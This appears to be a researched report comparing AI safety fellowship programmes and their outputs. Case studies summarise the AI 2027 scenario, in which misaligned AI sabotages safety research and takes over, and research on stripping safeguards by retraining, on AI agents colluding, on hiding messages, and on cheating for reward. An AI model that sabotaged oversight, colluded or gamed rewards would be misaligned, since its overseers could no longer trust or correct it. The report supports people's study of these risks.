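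This takes up a thirteenth of the programme, and applicants accept a place without knowing which project they will work on. They may be matched to a second or third choice. The person who proposed a project can't pick the individual fellows either, whereas a MATS mentor would. LASR Labs seems to accept these drawbacks because it promises a submitted paper, and a team is less likely to miss the deadline if it starts from a question that an experienced researcher has already vetted.

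### AI 2027, from a fellowship draft to a published scenario

Astra's best-known output, *AI 2027*, is close to being the project of a mentor, Kokotajlo, who had written a shorter scenario in August 2021. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) credits that scenario with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, that training runs would cost $100 million and that governments would restrict exports of AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who joined the team later, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to produce the promised sequel.

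Eli Lifland, one of the two Astra fellows involved, explained the story's purpose in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research. He argued that many people said AI systems might take over, but few had worked out what that would look like step by step. The team wanted a story detailed enough for others to disagree with particular events in it. They knew that each added detail made the whole story less likely, and tried to be as specific as they could while remaining plausible.

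The team started from Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI could match people at essentially all work, which was 2027 when the writing began. By publication his estimate had moved later, though the whole team still thought 2027 was among the most likely years. Romeo Dean, the other fellow, forecast how much computing power the companies would have, and much of that work was used directly in the story. To decide what goals the AI systems would have, the team listed hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. Lifland remembers giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

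The forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive, and how quickly it would then improve, came late in the project. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. Lifland said these forecasts mainly explain the authors' reasoning. Because the date came before the forecasts, they provide weaker independent support for 2027.

The story begins in mid-2025, with AI systems getting better at programming and speeding up AI research. By early 2027 they come close to fully automating coding. China steals the leading American company's model, which intensifies the race between the two countries. Over about a year, the systems improve themselves from automated coders to superintelligence, which far surpasses the best people at every intellectual task. Staff find signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials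 and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

AI 2027 has two endings. If the committee chooses to race, misaligned systems gradually take over the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it chooses to slow down, the company spends a few months moving to a safer way of building AI, and its systems turn out to be aligned. The writers thought the race more likely. They also tried to write a good ending in which alignment needed a much longer pause, but gave up because they could not make the international politics believable. That failure is perhaps the most informative result of the exercise, although it reflects the political judgement of a few people who share many assumptions.

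Lifland and Dean trace the scenario's origin to Astra, saying on Constellation's website that they first worked with Kokotajlo there. Constellation chose to publish that testimonial, but Lifland's interview supports the timing. He dated the first version to early 2024, when Astra was running, and said he wrote the first draft with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and the three worked full-time for about nine more months, with Dean part-time. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thought probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

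Astra can therefore be credited with a first draft and with introducing two authors to a third, but most of the work came afterwards. Kokotajlo might well have written a sequel without the fellowship, though probably with different people and perhaps later. Lifland and Dean also describe themselves as co-founders of the AI Futures Project, while Alexander names only Kokotajlo as founder, so accounts differ on how much of the organisation goes back to Astra. The scenario came out on 3 April 2025 and quickly found an audience. Within two weeks, in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) were discussing the attention it had received. Attention was one of the authors' aims, but it isn't evidence that the forecast was right.

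### Deep Ignorance and the credit due to ERA

The second case began outside the fellowship. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and a little extra training is enough to undo most safeguards. Refusal training, for example, teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers could instead stop a model from learning such knowledge by removing the relevant documents from the text it first trains on.

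Kyle O'Brien and his colleagues used biology as the test case. They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. The filter kept any training document with fewer than two of those terms, which cleared more than 90% of the text with little computation. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

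To measure the result, they adapted WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless topics related to biological weapons. The original test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

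On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and their general knowledge scores did not fall. The team then attacked the models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text related to threats. The filtered models recovered some of the knowledge but still scored well below the unfiltered model. By the team's measure, they resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards.

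A filtered model could still use dangerous information if a user or search tool put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped prevent this. No defence the team tried worked when an attacker both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt. The models were small and less capable than leading open models of their size, so the results may not apply to more capable ones.

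A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* worried that a sufficiently capable model could work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and physics. The experiments cannot settle this because the models tested were too weak to attempt it. O'Brien reported that Anthropic later obtained similar results with a different method, but that OpenAI's results on filtering had been negative.

According to the statement of contributions in *Deep Ignorance*, the question came from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and releases open models. The paper presents the work as part of EleutherAI's research on managing the risks of open-weight models. ERA partly funded O'Brien, who led the filtering and training. Other organisations donated or lent the computing power.

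ERA's claim to have contributed more than money to *Deep Ignorance* rests on a testimonial. In *Alumni outcomes*, ERA quotes a 2025 fellow, presumably O'Brien, who says it had "a big counterfactual impact" on the paper and on how the team publicised it. The fellow says advice from a research manager, visiting speakers and other fellows led to a focus on getting the work in front of people at leading AI companies. This is a believable account of help with dissemination, but it doesn't suggest that ERA shaped the experiments. The timing also makes that unlikely, because the paper came out in August 2025 and the team had almost certainly begun training models before an eight-week summer fellowship could have had much influence.

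The fellow's gratitude may well be sincere, but O'Brien did not stay independent of ERA for long. In October 2025 he announced that he would be a research manager for its winter fellowship (O'Brien, 2025). The call for that cohort listed the safety of open-weight models as an example of what ERA fellows study.

O'Brien's case supports ERA's way of choosing projects. A programme that matched him to a mentor's question might have pulled him away from a nearly finished paper, but ERA let him bring it with him. He has since been building Geodesic Research, a laboratory for safety experiments that need a lot of computing power, and has kept working on training data. In a later experiment, he and his collaborators removed almost all discussion of AI from a model's training text, which improved its alignment only modestly. Adding invented text that portrayed AI positively improved alignment far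 more.

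## What changes when fellows work in teams?

LASR Labs is the only one of the five programmes that puts every fellow in a team, with three or four people responsible for the same paper. Fellows in the other four may talk every day, but often only one of them is responsible for a given project, even if a mentor proposed it.

### Thirteen weeks at LASR Labs

People apply to LASR Labs as a whole rather than to a particular supervisor. Staff make offers after a skills assessment and an interview. LASR Labs had not announced its winter 2027 supervisors when applications opened, so it named earlier ones, including researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Applicants for summer 2024 were slightly better off, because LASR Labs (2024) planned to finalize its supervisors a week before sending offers.

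At LASR Labs, fellows compare candidate projects in week 0, before staff match them into teams. LASR justifies this step by arguing that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. Fellows had about 12 projects to choose from in summer 2024, but only "a handful" in later rounds. The summer 2024 cohort produced five papers, so roughly seven of the proposed projects probably were not assigned a team.

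Each team then has twelve weeks (eleven in summer 2024) to write and submit a paper. Staff hold workshops on writing, engineering and research, invite speakers, offer career coaching and check on progress. In summer 2024, only the progress checks were compulsory. The paper can be a conference paper, a workshop paper or a preprint, which a team can post online without peer review. In 2024 each team was also supposed to publish a blog post about its paper, but LASR Labs no longer mentions the post in its calls for applications.

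LASR Labs has always recommended the format to people who like working in a team, with "group accountability", and who want to write an academic paper. For winter 2027, it contrasted its teams more sharply with "programmes structured around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration". It also gave a new reason for working in teams, the rigour that three or four people can achieve full-time. It didn't explain how, but presumably members can check each other's code and run control experiments that a lone fellow has no time for.

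The timing may be related to AI. In 2024, LASR Labs offered fellows pair programming and sessions to improve their machine learning skills. In 2026, it offered guidance on automating research. If AI agents write more of the code, additional team members become less useful for coding and more useful for checking the results.

### How far a supervisor's hour goes

The shortage of mentors may be the best reason for using teams, although LASR Labs does not cite it. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS observed that mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss technical matters with fellows.

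If a group of mentors has 100 hours a week in total and a fellow working alone needs one hour, the group can take 100 fellows. If a team of four also needs only one hour, the same mentors can take 400. In general, if a team of *n* people needs *h* hours a week, mentors can take *n*/*h* fellows for each hour they have, so the gain shrinks as the team needs more attention.

| Format | Mentor hours per project each week | Fellows | Projects |
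|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Team of four | 1 | 400 | 100 |
| Team of four | 2 | 200 | 50 |
| Team of four | 4 | 100 | 25 |

The true figure for LASR Labs probably lies between the second and third rows. This is a guess, because LASR Labs does not state its supervisors' hours, though one fellow from summer 2024 described a supervisor as "very hands-on". As a rougher check, LASR Labs had six supervisors in winter 2026, so if each took one team, they had three to four fellows each, or 18 to 24 in total. MATS had about 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026. At that ratio, the 63 applicants on its waiting list would have needed more than 50 additional mentors, compared with 16 if they had worked in teams of four with one mentor per team.

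Each fellow in a team gets less individual attention from the mentor. If a team of four divides an hour a week equally, each fellow gets 15 minutes, although all four hear the whole conversation. Teammates can answer some of the questions that a lone fellow would save for the mentor. They also have to coordinate, and a team of four has six pairs of people who may misunderstand each other.

A poor research question also wastes more work in a team. Over twelve weeks, a supervisor who spends one hour a week on a project has twelve hours to guide it. In that time a lone fellow does twelve weeks of work, and a team of four does 48. If the project is a dead end, the team loses four times as much labour, which is a good reason to vet projects before the programme and spend week 0 comparing them.

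Teams can therefore bring more people into a field short of mentors, but they don't increase the number of questions mentors can supervise. Mentors supervise 100 projects in both of the first two rows of the table. The value of the extra 300 people depends on whether the field lacks people to run experiments or people to think of them. LASR Labs tells applicants that hiring managers rank research taste among the skills they most want, and a fellow probably develops less of it when sharing a question with three others.

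In 2023, the PIBBSS fellowship tried a different remedy for the field's shortage of mentors. It let some fellows work more independently when its organisers liked the proposed research and had enough evidence that the fellow could manage. In PIBBSS's *Retrospective*, the organisers judged that this had essentially worked and could partly relieve the shortage. This approach saves more mentor time than putting fellows in teams, but it suits only people who already need little mentoring.

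### *A is for Absorption*

One team from summer 2024 studied a popular interpretability tool. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, and that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap. This overlap makes individual neurons hard to interpret.

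A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to untangle the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation *a* into a list of values *f* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), where the function σ sets most of the values to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as *â* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>. Each entry in *f* is called a latent, and a latent fires when its value is above zero. Training penalises the difference between *a* and *â*, and usually also the total activity in *f*, so that only a few latents fire at a time. Researchers hope each latent will then stand for one concept that a person can recognise.

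Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a latent that seems to stand for a concept often fails to fire in some cases where the concept is present, and that the training itself is the cause. For example, an easily interpretable autoencoder would fire two latents for the word "short", one for "starts with S" and one for "short". But the autoencoder can build the S direction into the "short" latent and leave the "starts with S" latent silent, which the team named absorption. This rebuilds the activation just as well and incurs a smaller penalty because only one latent fires. If the two directions are at right angles and every latent's direction has length 1, the total activity falls from 2 to about 1.4.

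The team first showed the effect in a toy model with four invented features, whose true directions they knew. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then changed one thing, so that the second feature appeared only when the first was also present. The first latent now fired only when the second feature was absent, and the second latent represented both features together. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

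For real models they needed a concept with a known right answer, so they chose the first letter of a word. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for it. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from the activations, and none of the autoencoders matched it. Autoencoders that allowed few latents to fire were usually right when a letter's latent fired, but they missed many words. Allowing more latents to fire reduced the misses but led to more false identifications.

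One latent looked like a good detector for words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as close to the probe's S direction as the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent does when active, so it supplied about as much of the S direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the team first removed its S component, switching it off made little difference. This showed that the "short" latent carried the information the S latent appeared to track.

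Chanin and colleagues then measured how often absorption occurred. Larger autoencoders sometimes split a concept harmlessly, for example into one latent for capital L and one for small l, so the team grouped such latents before counting. They counted a word as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, the whole group missed it, and one other latent clearly represented the letter. Absorption occurred in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in larger autoencoders and in those that allowed fewer latents to fire. They concluded that adjusting size and sparsity would not be enough to fix it.

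The result matters for safety because a latent that appears to track deception might fail to fire in some deceptive cases, and a researcher who inspects only the cases where it fires would miss them. The experiments do not show how often this happens for deception, which lacks the clear right answers available for letters. The measure stops working after layer 17 of a model whose layers run from 0 to 25, because by then the model has moved the letter information elsewhere. The team chose the measure's thresholds by inspecting the data, and thought it probably undercounted absorption.

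The paper came out as a preprint in September 2024, the month the programme ended. The current version cites papers from a 2025 conference, so it was revised after the programme, and readers can't tell how much of the work the team completed in its eleven weeks.

### Workshops and main conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the most prestigious are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each also hosts workshops, which are smaller meetings on particular subjects. Workshops usually have lighter review and accept unfinished work, so a workshop paper is weaker evidence of quality than a main conference paper.

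LASR Labs' groups wrote five papers in summer 2023. When AI Safety Hub described them, NeurIPS workshops had accepted three and two were still under review. The accepted papers covered collusion between AI agents, a method for extracting a model's hidden knowledge, and the effects of reinforcement learning on language models. LASR Labs has since said that four of the five groups had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, so one of the two papers under review was probably accepted at ICLR's main conference.

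According to LASR Labs (2025), NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from summer 2024. One was *A is for Absorption*. Another studied whether language models could hide messages to each other in ordinary text, and a third tested whether honest models could learn to cheat for reward within a single conversation.

The record for 2025 is less clear. LASR Labs says that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. In its winter 2027 call, it reports three papers in the main conference at NeurIPS 2025, one as an oral presentation, but does not name them. The spring cohort wrote six papers if all three were its own, or four if one came from an earlier cohort. The revised *A is for Absorption* may well be one of the three. LASR Labs also reports a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop, without saying which cohort won it.

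| Cohort | Papers | Accepted at workshops | Accepted at main conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 5 | 3 at NeurIPS | Probably 1 at ICLR |
| Summer 2024 | 5 | 5 at NeurIPS | Perhaps 1, after revision |
| Spring 2025 | 4 to 6 | — | Half, at NeurIPS |
| Summer 2025 and later | — | — | — |

A dash means LASR Labs has given no separate figure. Riggs and Robertson wrote in *LASR Labs* (2025), before the summer 2025 teams had finished, that most of that cohort's projects dealt with monitoring and controlling AI systems. The summer 2026 cohort ended on 16 October, too recently to have a conference record.

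All these figures come from LASR Labs itself, which doesn't say how many times a team submitted a paper before a conference accepted it. Even so, three papers in the main conference at NeurIPS is a good result for a programme that takes about 20 people at a time. It is weak evidence that working in teams helps, though. The programme has used teams since 2023, so the team format cannot explain why the results improved. Over the same period, LASR Labs began to pay its fellows, required all of them to work full-time and added a week to the programme. It may also have attracted stronger applicants.

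### What a fellow gives up

A student who blogs as yeedrag applied to several fellowships and disliked how LASR Labs assigns projects. Applicants cannot know whether any project will interest them, which seemed risky for someone with a clear agenda. The student accepted a place at Astra before the final LASR Labs interview.

yeedrag got one detail wrong, in that LASR Labs collects preferences for projects before it forms the teams. The objection still holds. yeedrag had already run into the same problem at MARS, a mostly online programme that showed applicants its projects only after a first round of selection, and none of them appealed.

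In 2023, LASR Labs partly accommodated fellows' preferences by giving every fellow one of their top-rated projects. But a fellow can rate a project highly because the others are worse, and recent rounds have offered fewer projects, which makes a disappointing choice more likely. Choosing from a set list is much less of a problem for fellows who haven't yet settled on a subject, and they may benefit from spending a week comparing several agendas.

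Joint work also makes it harder to judge each person's contribution. LASR Labs tells applicants that a published paper will be evidence that they can do research. *A is for Absorption* has six authors, and a note lists the first four as equal contributors. An employer cannot tell from the note who thought of the toy model or wrote most of the code. The reference list gives a clue about one of the four, David Chanin, by naming him as an author of SAELens, the software the team used to train its toy autoencoders. The other three would have to rely on recommendations, interviews or other work.

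Authors can reduce this problem by describing their contributions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of AI agents, has several authors, two of whom received stipends from MATS. According to its contribution statement, one of the two led the project, developed the method and helped write the paper, while the other helped collect and label the data. LASR Labs teams could add a similar statement with very little effort, though it might cause arguments among people who agreed at the start to share the credit.

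Working in a team may also hide a weak fellow from the supervisor, who sees the combined result. But teammates who share a deadline are likely to notice when someone has stopped making progress, which a fellow working alone can conceal for longer.

Nobody seems to have used data to compare team projects with individual ones. After the summer 2024 round, LASR Labs (2024) asked fellows how likely they were to recommend the programme, and the average answer was 9.25 out of 10. Its net promoter score, the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below, was +75. One fellow said that working in a team sped up the research. These fellows had chosen a programme that advertises teamwork, and LASR Labs picked which comments to publish, so the results are weak evidence of how the same people would have done alone.

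Comparing LASR Labs with MATS or ERA would not isolate the effect of teamwork, because the programmes also differ in length, subjects, selection and expected output. MATS could test this better, since some of its fellows work alone and others in pairs or small groups under the same rules. It could compare what fellows in each format produced per hour of mentoring, and whether they were doing independent research a year or two later. For a fair test, the same mentors would need to supervise both formats, because mentors who prefer teams may differ in other ways from those who don't.

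## Why are the programmes in Berkeley, London and Cambridge?

A mentor with an hour or two a week can't answer every question a fellow has, so fellows also depend on other people working nearby. MATS and Astra gather most of their fellows in Berkeley, where many AI safety researchers already worked. LASR Labs and Pivotal share an office in London, which had people who wanted to do the same work but could not or would not move to California. ERA has its own office in Cambridge, where its founder was a student.

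### Constellation

Constellation started as a project of Redwood Research. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* records a $3 million grant in June 2023 for Constellation's Berkeley office. People from about 20 organisations used the office, including some Open Philanthropy staff. Nate Thomas, who co-founded Redwood and led it for two years, then became Constellation's chief executive, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. Constellation Institute, an independent non-profit, now runs the centre. Its interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, used to work at Coefficient Giving.

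The centre occupies seven floors and houses more than 25 organisations working on evaluations, alignment, control, governance and policy. Constellation tells Astra applicants they will have access to more than 300 weekly visitors. But Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, a call for established researchers, mentions just over 100 researchers working on its main subjects. The larger number presumably includes people who come for a meeting or an event, so the smaller one is a better guide to how many people a fellow could ask for advice.

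The visiting researchers already work full-time on AI safety, at universities, non-profits, AI companies or in government. Constellation admits a new group each quarter for three to six months. It pays for their travel, housing and meals but gives no stipend, and expects them in the office at least three days a week on average. Astra fellows therefore work near experienced people other than their mentors. The visitors come partly to find collaborators, and the two groups meet at shared meals, weekly seminars and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a possible crisis.

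### LISA

LISA opened in September 2023. Its first team was Fox, Brozowski and four others, including Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who also run MATS. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues explained the choice of London in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*. They wrote that it was the only place outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and that the British government had just set up its own AI safety institute. They added that many researchers and engineers in London wanted to work on safety but were held back from moving by visas, partners, family or culture. They also considered British immigration rules easier than American ones, and gave this as one reason several programmes already brought fellows to LISA.

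LISA's building houses Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. LISA lists ARENA, PIBBSS, MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal among the programmes it hosts. Researchers employed elsewhere can also take desks, though LISA charges long-term residents. Fox and colleagues gave modest examples of what an ordinary office lacks, such as someone who can help install machine learning software or spend ten minutes finding flaws in an interpretability idea. This kind of help is probably most useful to LASR Labs teams, who have only twelve weeks to submit a paper.

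In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight, then the only MATS staff member in London, wrote that fellows had said they were more productive at LISA and that many had found collaborators there. One took a job with an organisation in the building. Sleight knew the fellows well, but he also sat on LISA's advisory board.

The programmes in Berkeley and London are connected. LISA became a registered charity in January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, and its trustees include Kidd (Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*). Open Philanthropy has supported both buildings, and its *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records a grant of £1,268,000 in March 2025.

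### ERA and the University of Cambridge

Nandini Shiralkar founded ERA's fellowship in 2021 while studying engineering at Cambridge. Trinity College described her in *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023) as one of its students, who had devised the programme and secured its funding from Open Philanthropy.

When the fellowship separated from the student group, a reader of the announcement thought it should keep "Cambridge" in its name for the prestige. ERA replied that the new name left it free to run a similar programme elsewhere. ERA has run its main fellowship in Cambridge ever since and still calls it the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, so it has kept most of the prestige.

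ERA, which runs the Cambridge fellowship, is separate from the University of Cambridge. It has its own office and pays the fellows itself. Its connection to the university is mainly through people. University researchers are among its mentors, and it promises fellows daily opportunities to discuss their work with "the community at the University of Cambridge". ERA's *Join the Team*, a recruitment document from 2025, describes these connections as "strong ties". In summer 2025, ERA housed its fellows together at Emmanuel College, but living there did not make them members of the university. MATS is similarly independent of UC Berkeley. It sometimes supports mentors there, but does not give its fellows student cards.

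ERA says on its homepage that it will cover lodging for the January 2027 cohort, but its more detailed list of benefits doesn't include lodging, so applicants should ask before budgeting.

Fellows who want to stay in Cambridge can turn to other groups there. In April 2025, for example, Meridian and Cambridge AI Safety Hub ran a week-long programme to help researchers turn their ideas into funding proposals. It was for people who had finished a programme such as ERA or MATS and did not know how to start a full-time project.

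### What immigration rules allow

Immigration rules affect where a fellow can go, and the programmes offer very different amounts of help with them. The table gives each programme's latest policy and the cohort it applied to.

| Programme | Help with visas | Cohort |
|---|---|---|
| MATS in Berkeley | Provides J-1 visas, which are for exchange visitors | January 2027 |
| MATS in London | None | January 2027 |
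| Astra | Support and guidance | January 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Cannot sponsor visas | May and July 2026 |
| ERA | Visa support, including the cost | January 2027 |
| Pivotal | Advice and some financial help; fellows obtain their own documents | Summer 2024 |

According to an earlier edition of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS expected foreign fellows to use a B-1 business visa, which allowed up to 180 days, or the visa waiver, which allowed 90. Either was long enough for the main programme, but an extension of four months or more would have taken a fellow past both limits. This may be one reason why MATS then preferred London for extensions. In its *Frequently asked questions* for winter 2027, MATS offers J-1 visas and recommends Berkeley, London or Washington for the extension, without preferring any of them. But fellows on a J-1 cannot take part in Berkeley part-time.

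MATS still uses London as a fallback, saying it can probably place fellows there if they have trouble getting a US visa. It doesn't help with British visas, so the fallback works best for people who can already work in Britain or can easily get permission. A fellow who needs visas for both countries may have to get the British one without help or ask to work remotely.

Astra's "support and guidance" may not include visa sponsorship. Constellation says it can "probably" sponsor visas for a small number of people in its residency for founders of new organisations, which begins in January 2027, and warns that some may have to start late. A late start would also matter for Astra fellows, because their programme lasts only five months.

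Anthropic required fellows in its May and July 2026 cohorts to have full-time permission to work in the US, Britain or Canada and to stay in that country during the programme. This restriction is specific to the fellowship, as the company sponsors visas for its permanent staff and retains an immigration lawyer. Constellation recruits for the programme and runs its Berkeley workspace, but it does not give Anthropic's fellows the visa support it offers Astra fellows, so they must obtain permission to work themselves. Anthropic also accepted remote fellows, but only within the same three countries. The rule may change for the January 2027 cohort, which USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* advertised to engineering students.

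Britain is easier for a short stay. According to Pivotal's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024), fellows could enter as ordinary visitors under a provision for academics, and people of many nationalities needed no visa. Pivotal advised them to carry its invitation letter and proof of accommodation and onward travel. The guidance did not cover stays of more than six months or people who planned to take a job in Britain on the same entry. Pivotal now offers extensions of up to six months after its nine-week programme, for a total of about eight months. If the same rules apply, a foreign fellow who wants to spend all of that time in London needs another kind of permission.

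### Does it matter that fellows are in the same place?

In its call for founders, Constellation makes the most developed argument for working in person. It compares Berkeley's place in AI safety with Silicon Valley's place in technology. Economic geographers call such places clusters, where organisations are close enough to share workers, investors and infrastructure. Constellation argues that people in a cluster also pick up tacit knowledge, which they learn from experience but rarely write down. MATS makes a similar point about research taste, which newcomers learn mostly by watching good researchers choose and abandon projects.

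The comparison with Silicon Valley is imperfect because engineers and companies there have years to exchange knowledge, whereas a fellow may have ten weeks. The shortage of mentors is a better argument for working in person. In a building with 100 researchers, a fellow can get advice over lunch without using up their mentor's weekly hour. A remote fellow can message the same people, but is less likely to know whom to ask and has to ask strangers.

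Fellows and researchers often describe this kind of help. Martin Soto, who took part in Astra and now works at the UK AI Security Institute, praised "endless conversations" with his mentor and others at Constellation. Ram Eirik Glomseth, an undergraduate in ERA's 2023 cohort, told Trinity that he was surprised by how willingly senior researchers advised him and introduced him to other experts. Sam Marks of Anthropic says that talking to researchers at Constellation was essential to forming his views on which safety research to prioritise.

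Most of this is testimony that the programmes chose to publish. Aryan Bhatt, for example, claims that Constellation has the highest density of AI safety talent in the world, but he works for Redwood, which set up Constellation. Constellation also says that some papers exist only because their authors met there. That is plausible, but the authors cannot know whom they would otherwise have met. Fox and colleagues gave no figures for their claim that researchers are less productive when they work alone.

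Nobody seems to have published a proper comparison of in-person and remote fellows. The closest evidence comes from MATS, which reported that remote fellows in winter 2023–24 gained fewer contacts, but only five fellows were fully remote. Anthropic could compare its remote fellows with those in its shared workspaces, though people who choose to stay at home may differ in other ways. MATS could make a more interesting comparison, because some of its fellows end up in London after failing to get a US visa. Visa problems probably have little to do with research ability, so if enough fellows were affected, their later work could show whether Berkeley has an advantage over London's smaller cluster.

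The programmes differ in how much in-person attendance they expect. Constellation does not let visiting researchers and founders take part remotely, but accepts three days a week in person. MATS considers remote fellows case by case, depending mainly on the mentor, and cites family obligations as a good reason.

Remote programmes can reach people whom none of these arrangements suit, and they save money on housing, travel and offices. According to MATS's figures, each additional fellow cost $40,800 in 2026, of which about $29,300 was for things other than the stipend. The saving would be smaller than that, because a remote fellow would still need computing and staff time. If it were $15,000 per fellow, a cohort of 120 would save $1.8 million, enough for about 70 more remote fellows at $25,800 each.

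At its summer 2026 ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor, however, MATS would need nearly 60 more mentors for those 70 fellows, and saving money on housing does not directly relieve the shortage of mentors. The case for remote work is therefore stronger for programmes like SPAR, which accepts less experienced mentors and asks for less of participants' time. SPAR's spring 2026 round had many more projects than any of the London or Cambridge fellowships could supervise, but it is unknown whether its participants learn as much.

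### The cost of concentration

A requirement to move excludes people with children or sick relatives, or with partners who cannot leave their jobs. People whose passports make entry difficult may be unable to take up a funded place. Pivotal advised fellows from countries whose citizens face close scrutiny to read the government's guidance on documents carefully, and told anyone who had been refused entry to Britain to contact its staff.

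According to Trinity, ERA's 2023 fellows came from the US, France, the Netherlands, Dubai, Israel, South Africa, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Most of these places are rich, and none is in Latin America or East Asia. In 2025 ERA claimed to have supported over 120 researchers from more than 10 countries through its fellowship and conferences, and it now claims more than 200 from over 30 countries through its programmes. The two counts may not cover the same activities, but a programme in one small city can evidently draw people from many countries if it pays for their travel and helps with visas.

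Concentration also keeps bringing the same people together. Aris Richardson, a psychology graduate of UC Berkeley, went to Cambridge as an ERA fellow in 2023, later worked at MATS and now manages research programmes at Constellation. Morgan Simpson, who leads research management at Constellation, previously worked for both Pivotal and ERA. Such moves can spread mistaken assumptions as quickly as good methods. Fox and colleagues recognised the risk of groupthink and said LISA would support a wide range of research agendas so that the agendas would not all fail together.

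CHERI's move from Switzerland to London in 2024 suggests that programmes elsewhere have struggled to stay outside these cities. Singapore may be a more lasting exception. By late 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Hub had several research streams of its own, and its special projects manager, Zac Richardson, was also a research manager for ERA's security residency. The University of Chicago's summer fellowship for students shows that a university can also provide a base outside the usual cities.

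## How close are the programmes to the employers who hire from them?

Most fellows hope to find a job in AI safety when the programme ends, and some work throughout it alongside people who could hire them. Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships of their own. Constellation tells applicants it expects many Astra fellows to join organisations that take part in the programme. LASR Labs, Pivotal and ERA draw their mentors from outside organisations, and no single employer backs any of the three. MATS falls between Astra and these British programmes in closeness to employers, because many of its mentors work for AI companies and choose their own fellows.

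| Programme | Where the mentors work | Who pays for the fellow | Tie to a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic, with some outsiders | Anthropic | No guarantee, but Anthropic looks for people who would want to work there |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | OpenAI | None announced |
| Astra | Non-profits, policy groups, a grantmaker and AI companies | Grants | Many fellows expected to join participating organisations |
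| MATS | AI companies, non-profits and government | Grants | None promised |
| LASR Labs | Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and universities | Grants | Recruits people who want a technical safety job within a year |
| Pivotal and ERA | Many outside bodies | Grants | None promised |

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, launched its fellowship in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. It had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year and concluded that mentoring newcomers could speed up its own safety work. It mainly wanted mid-career engineers and researchers who were unsure how to move into the field. The first fellows started in mid-March 2025 and worked for six months. Anthropic wanted each fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author.

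By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part in Anthropic's fellowship, which lasted four months. Anthropic now runs several cohorts a year. The fellowship has also expanded beyond safety. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) lists five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) and a track for economics, society and policy.

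The $3,850 weekly stipend comes to just over $65,000 in four months. Fellows in Britain received £2,310 a week in 2026, twice what LASR Labs will pay in 2027. Anthropic also budgets about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing, so one fellow can cost the company up to $125,000, not counting mentors' time.

Fellows are still outsiders in some respects. Anthropic said at the launch that it would not employ them, and they mostly use open models and the interfaces available to any customer. Mentors visit them in the shared offices in Berkeley and London.

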